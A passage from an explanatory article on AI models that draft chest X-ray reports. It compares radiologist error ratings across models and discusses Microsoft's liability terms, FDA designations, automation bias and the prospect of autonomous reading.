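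Metrics of this kind can also rank models differently. One of CARE-X's rewards was GREEN, which uses a language model to compare correct findings with significant errors. On two of the four collections, MedGemma scored better than CARE-X on GREEN but worse on CRIMSON.

### Going back to the image

Liu and colleagues also did what the metrics are meant to replace. They had four radiologists, from the United States, Canada and India, check drafts from four models against the X-rays themselves. These are the average numbers of errors per report:

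| Model | Significant false findings | Significant omissions | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.29 | 0.88 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.58 |
| MedVersa | 0.43 | 1.18 | 3.11 |
| MedGemma | 0.53 | 1.28 | 3.33 |

UniRG-CXR did best in the radiologists' ratings. These are better evidence than its leaderboard rank, even though the radiologists agreed with one another only moderately. They didn't rate a version from before reinforcement learning, so the rest of its training may explain part of the result.

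Its lead over GPT-5, a general-purpose model, is also much smaller here than on the automatic scores. On two other collections, GPT-5 scored well behind MedVersa on RadCliQ, yet the radiologists found fewer errors in GPT-5's drafts than in MedVersa's. The X-rays were different, which may explain part of this. But GPT-5 also had no special training in the style of the reference reports, and RadCliQ gives better scores to drafts with similar wording.

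All four models missed significant findings more often than they invented them, and UniRG-CXR missed them three times as often as it invented them. One of its drafts, for a man of about 90 who might have inhaled food or fluid, listed only a small effusion on the right and an opacity in the right lung. One radiologist counted six clinically significant omissions, including an effusion on the left, an enlarged heart and a feeding tube.

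## Who answers for the signed report

A radiologist who signs a draft becomes responsible for its mistakes. If UniRG-CXR fails to mention a feeding tube and nobody adds it, the signed report will omit it too. Lungren's plan therefore depends on how the radiologist checks and corrects the draft before signing it.

### What Lungren expects radiologists to do

When Lungren spoke to Henderson in December 2024, he pictured a radiologist who looks at the image, edits the draft and signs it. At that point he was only asking what might be possible.

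Four months later, Lee asked him whether human radiologists would be gone by 2028, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had once more or less predicted. Lungren answered that there was now "a clear line of sight to go from images to draft reports". He said hospitals' use of the drafts would depend heavily on the health system and its incentives. He thought the shortage of radiologists might lead to autonomous reads "across some segments of what we do", meaning AI would interpret and report some images without a radiologist's review. He called some form of this by 2028 "a reasonable expectation".

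Earlier in the conversation he had suggested a possible segment, the normal or nearly normal images a radiologist reads in a day, and asked whether AI could take on that work with a safety net. He didn't say whether the safety net would be a person or more software. He also said he didn't think anyone had worked out how radiologists and models should interact.

The 2024 and 2025 statements are consistent if they apply to different X-rays, with radiologists signing the reports on abnormal ones and software reporting the normal ones. But someone or something has to decide which X-rays are normal, and that is most of the job of reading them.

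His remark that research was not bearing out the old claim that AI and a human together beat either alone is harder to reconcile with the rest. If a radiologist's review doesn't improve on the model's draft, the signature gives patients someone to hold responsible without making the report any safer. But Lungren was talking about studies that compared doctors, GPT-4 and doctors using GPT-4 on a variety of tasks. Those studies are little guide to correcting X-ray drafts, where even the leading models make significant errors on most abnormal films and a radiologist has plenty to correct. Langlotz, the director of AIMI, told Hardner (2026) that much work remains on how radiologists and AI should work together, but he thinks radiologists should always stay in the loop, a firmer position than Lungren's.

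Lungren seems not to have said in print who should be liable when a signed draft turns out to be wrong. He and Justin Norden interviewed Bob Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, about liability and other topics for their podcast, Stanford Medicine's *AI in Healthcare* (2026), but the episode summary doesn't give Lungren's view. His comment about signing described a way of working and doesn't clearly take a legal position.

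### What Microsoft accepts responsibility for

Microsoft's terms for CxrReportGen Premium, the paid successor to CXRReportGen, are much more explicit. According to the model card, *CxrReportGen-Premium*, the company provides it for research and model development and does not intend customers to use it as supplied to write reports for patient care. Anyone who uses it bears "sole responsibility and liability", which includes checking the output, complying with healthcare law and obtaining any regulatory clearance.

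Microsoft's launch page, *Premium Healthcare AI models*, is more of a sales pitch. Microsoft opened a private preview in June 2026, at a planned price of $2.18 per 1,000 images. The first of the top uses listed on the page is drafting a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to edit or approve. The page also rules out autonomous use and requires a qualified clinician to be involved in every decision that affects a patient. The two documents are consistent if Microsoft is selling a component for others to build on. A hospital or software company would then have to test whatever it built, and obtain clearance where necessary, before using it on patients.

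On the same page, Microsoft notes that hospital executives want "one accountable vendor". It offers to be accountable for the service's availability and security and for the model's governance, but the customer remains responsible for whether a report is correct.

That is a lot to ask of a hospital, which can't inspect the model's weights and has to keep up with Microsoft's retraining. The model seems to have changed already. The launch page describes the same BiomedCLIP and Phi-3-Mini combination as the free version, while the model card, which is for version 2, lists the base model as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A hospital that had tested drafts from the first model would need to test again with the second.

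### What Dragon Copilot drafts

Dragon Copilot for radiologists is a finished application that works alongside PowerScribe One, Microsoft's dictation and reporting software. Microsoft introduced Dragon Copilot for radiologists as a preview in late 2025, in *Driving a unified AI experience at RSNA 2025*. The University of Rochester's hospital was still using it in preview the following March, according to Microsoft's *University of Rochester Medical Center improves the radiology experience with PowerScribe One* (2026).

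Between them, the two programs can give a radiologist several sorts of AI-written text, and only one involves a model interpreting the new image:

| Text | What the model works from | Who supplies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft impression, in PowerScribe One | The radiologist's own findings | Microsoft |
| Summary of earlier reports, in Dragon Copilot | Reports that radiologists have already signed | Microsoft |
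| Draft report content, in Dragon Copilot | The new image | The hospital or another company |

The hospitals featured in Microsoft's *How collaboration advances workflow-native AI*, from mid-2026, use the draft impressions and the summaries. Microsoft mentions no hospital there that was using image-based drafts in routine care. It does say that models derived from CxrReportGen Premium can plug into Dragon Copilot, so the research model can reach radiologists once a customer has adapted it.

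In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. Microsoft describes the third-party imaging tools it offers alongside PowerScribe as FDA-cleared. The hospital group St. Luke's uses one of them, a fracture detector from Gleamer. Microsoft says that CxrReportGen Premium is not a medical device, so a customer that adapts the model and uses its drafts in patient care has to work out whether the result needs clearance. Neither the launch announcement nor the 2026 update gives an FDA status for Dragon Copilot.

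Other companies are taking their drafting software to the FDA themselves. Reuter (2026) reported in June, in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, that Aidoc had received a "breakthrough" designation for a feature that would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). The designation gives a company more contact with the agency and a quicker review, but not permission to sell the product.

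### Will the radiologist catch the mistake?

All these arrangements rely on the person who signs. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion when one's own careful judgment would have been different. The safeguard is to read the film as if there were no draft, but an average saving of about half a minute leaves little time for that.

The best evidence that drafts can work in practice comes from the study behind that half-minute figure, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). It followed radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area, from November 2023 to April 2024. Northwestern's own model wrote the drafts, which appeared in PowerScribe a few seconds after the X-ray. The model had about 211 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.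 Its input included the name of the radiologist who would read the X-ray, presumably so it could match that person's style.

Other radiologists then rated 800 finished reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy between the half written with the model and the half written without it. Corrections to signed reports were similarly rare, at 17 among 11,980 reports with the model and 16 among the same number before it. The radiologists using the model also edited its drafts before signing them. In a typical chest report, their changes amounted to 31 percent of the draft's word count.

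This is reassuring, especially as it comes from ordinary clinical work. But only 12 radiologists read the chest X-rays, and Huang and colleagues compared each radiologist's reports with his or her own earlier ones instead of assigning drafts at random. Agreement among the raters was only fair. The sample was also too small to detect a rare but serious problem. If drafts led to one extra dangerous omission in every 200 reports, the 400 drafted reports would contain about two. The count of corrections includes only mistakes that someone later noticed. The timings also don't distinguish time saved on typing from time saved on looking at the images.

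A more direct test would be to put known errors into drafts and count how many remain in the signed reports. Huang and colleagues didn't do that, so their study can't show what share of a draft's errors a radiologist catches.

Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, is more doubtful about the time saved. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, she warns of automation bias and says that revising a draft can be as much work as writing a report from scratch, or more. She cites a study in which chest radiologists accepted 64 percent of more than 1,500 AI drafts without changes, which leaves over a third to fix. In her own comparison of four models, the share of acceptable drafts ranged from 28 to 67 percent. The Northwestern radiologists edited heavily and still saved time, so revision isn't always that much work. The effort probably depends on whether radiologists are correcting wording or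 findings.

Better drafts won't necessarily solve the problem, because a radiologist who finds a serious error once a month is reminded to check far less often than one who has to fix every third draft.

### If the case goes to court

Microsoft's terms bind its customers but don't determine what a patient can claim. American courts often hold the physician responsible in malpractice cases that involve AI, although liability can extend to the hospital, according to AJMC (2026), the website of the *American Journal of Managed Care*. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that he expects AI companies to be in a better position to protect themselves. Terms like Microsoft's are one way to do so.

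Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI can help or hurt a radiologist's defence. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, about half of the participants sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown who worked on the research, warns of an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss something that the AI found.

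These jurors were judging detection software, but the penalty could plausibly apply to a radiologist who deletes a correct sentence from a draft. The deletion may also be on record. Northwestern's system stored each draft, the final report and the time spent on it, which is useful for research and presumably also to a patient's lawyer.

Newer research that Bernstein discussed with AJMC suggests that jurors also care whether a radiologist using AI reviewed the images once or twice. A second review may reduce the radiologist's liability, according to AJMC. Reading the images, opening the draft and then returning to the images is probably the safest way to use a draft, medically and legally, but it is also the least likely to save time because of the extra review.

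### X-rays that no radiologist reads

At the meeting where Microsoft introduced Dragon Copilot for radiologists, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should interpret chest X-rays on its own. Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors no longer use the chest X-ray for diagnosis, so reporting one no longer requires a medical degree or radiology training, and AI is "more than capable" of it. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4 percent of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6 percent with Jha. RSNA doesn't give the number of respondents, and they were judging 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence against a forecast about 2028.

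Jha has a point if he means that many chest X-rays only confirm what the doctors already know, or that a CT scan will follow anyway. But some X-rays determine what doctors do next. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a large pneumothorax whom the emergency department sent home after a preliminary reading missed it. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist reviewed the film.

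In that case, software that scanned the model's drafts for urgent pneumothoraxes had detected the problem, but it was running silently as a trial, so nobody received the alert. Across 97,651 X-rays, the final reports contained 33 unexpected pneumothoraxes that met the team's criteria for urgency and led a radiologist to contact the patient's doctors. The software flagged 24 of them. For the other nine, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but still contacted the doctors. Without a radiologist reading the films, nobody would have done so. The same software looks very useful for alerting radiologists to urgent films sooner.

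Hong sides with Gefter for now. She estimates that 15 to 20 percent of AI drafts contain hallucinated or unsupported statements, though she expects this to improve very soon. Her conditions for autonomy include no hallucinations at all and a clear legal framework for findings that AI misses. Requiring no hallucinations seems too strict, since human radiologists also make mistakes and hospitals still let them sign reports. The legal condition is harder to dismiss, because a model can't take legal responsibility. If no radiologist signed the report, someone would have to decide in advance whether the hospital or the manufacturer is responsible.

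Autonomous reading may arrive first in screening, where most results are normal. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that in September 2026 the company Vara obtained European certification for software that can report normal breast screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. If that is right, it is close to the limited autonomy Lungren forecast, though for mammograms.

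Microsoft says the University of Wisconsin is exploring whether CxrReportGen can automatically sort normal chest X-rays so that radiologists can concentrate on complex cases. Under Microsoft's current terms, a qualified clinician would still have to review the results. A hospital that wanted the autonomous reads Lungren expects by 2028 would need either new terms from Microsoft or a product whose maker is willing to have it certified for use without a radiologist.
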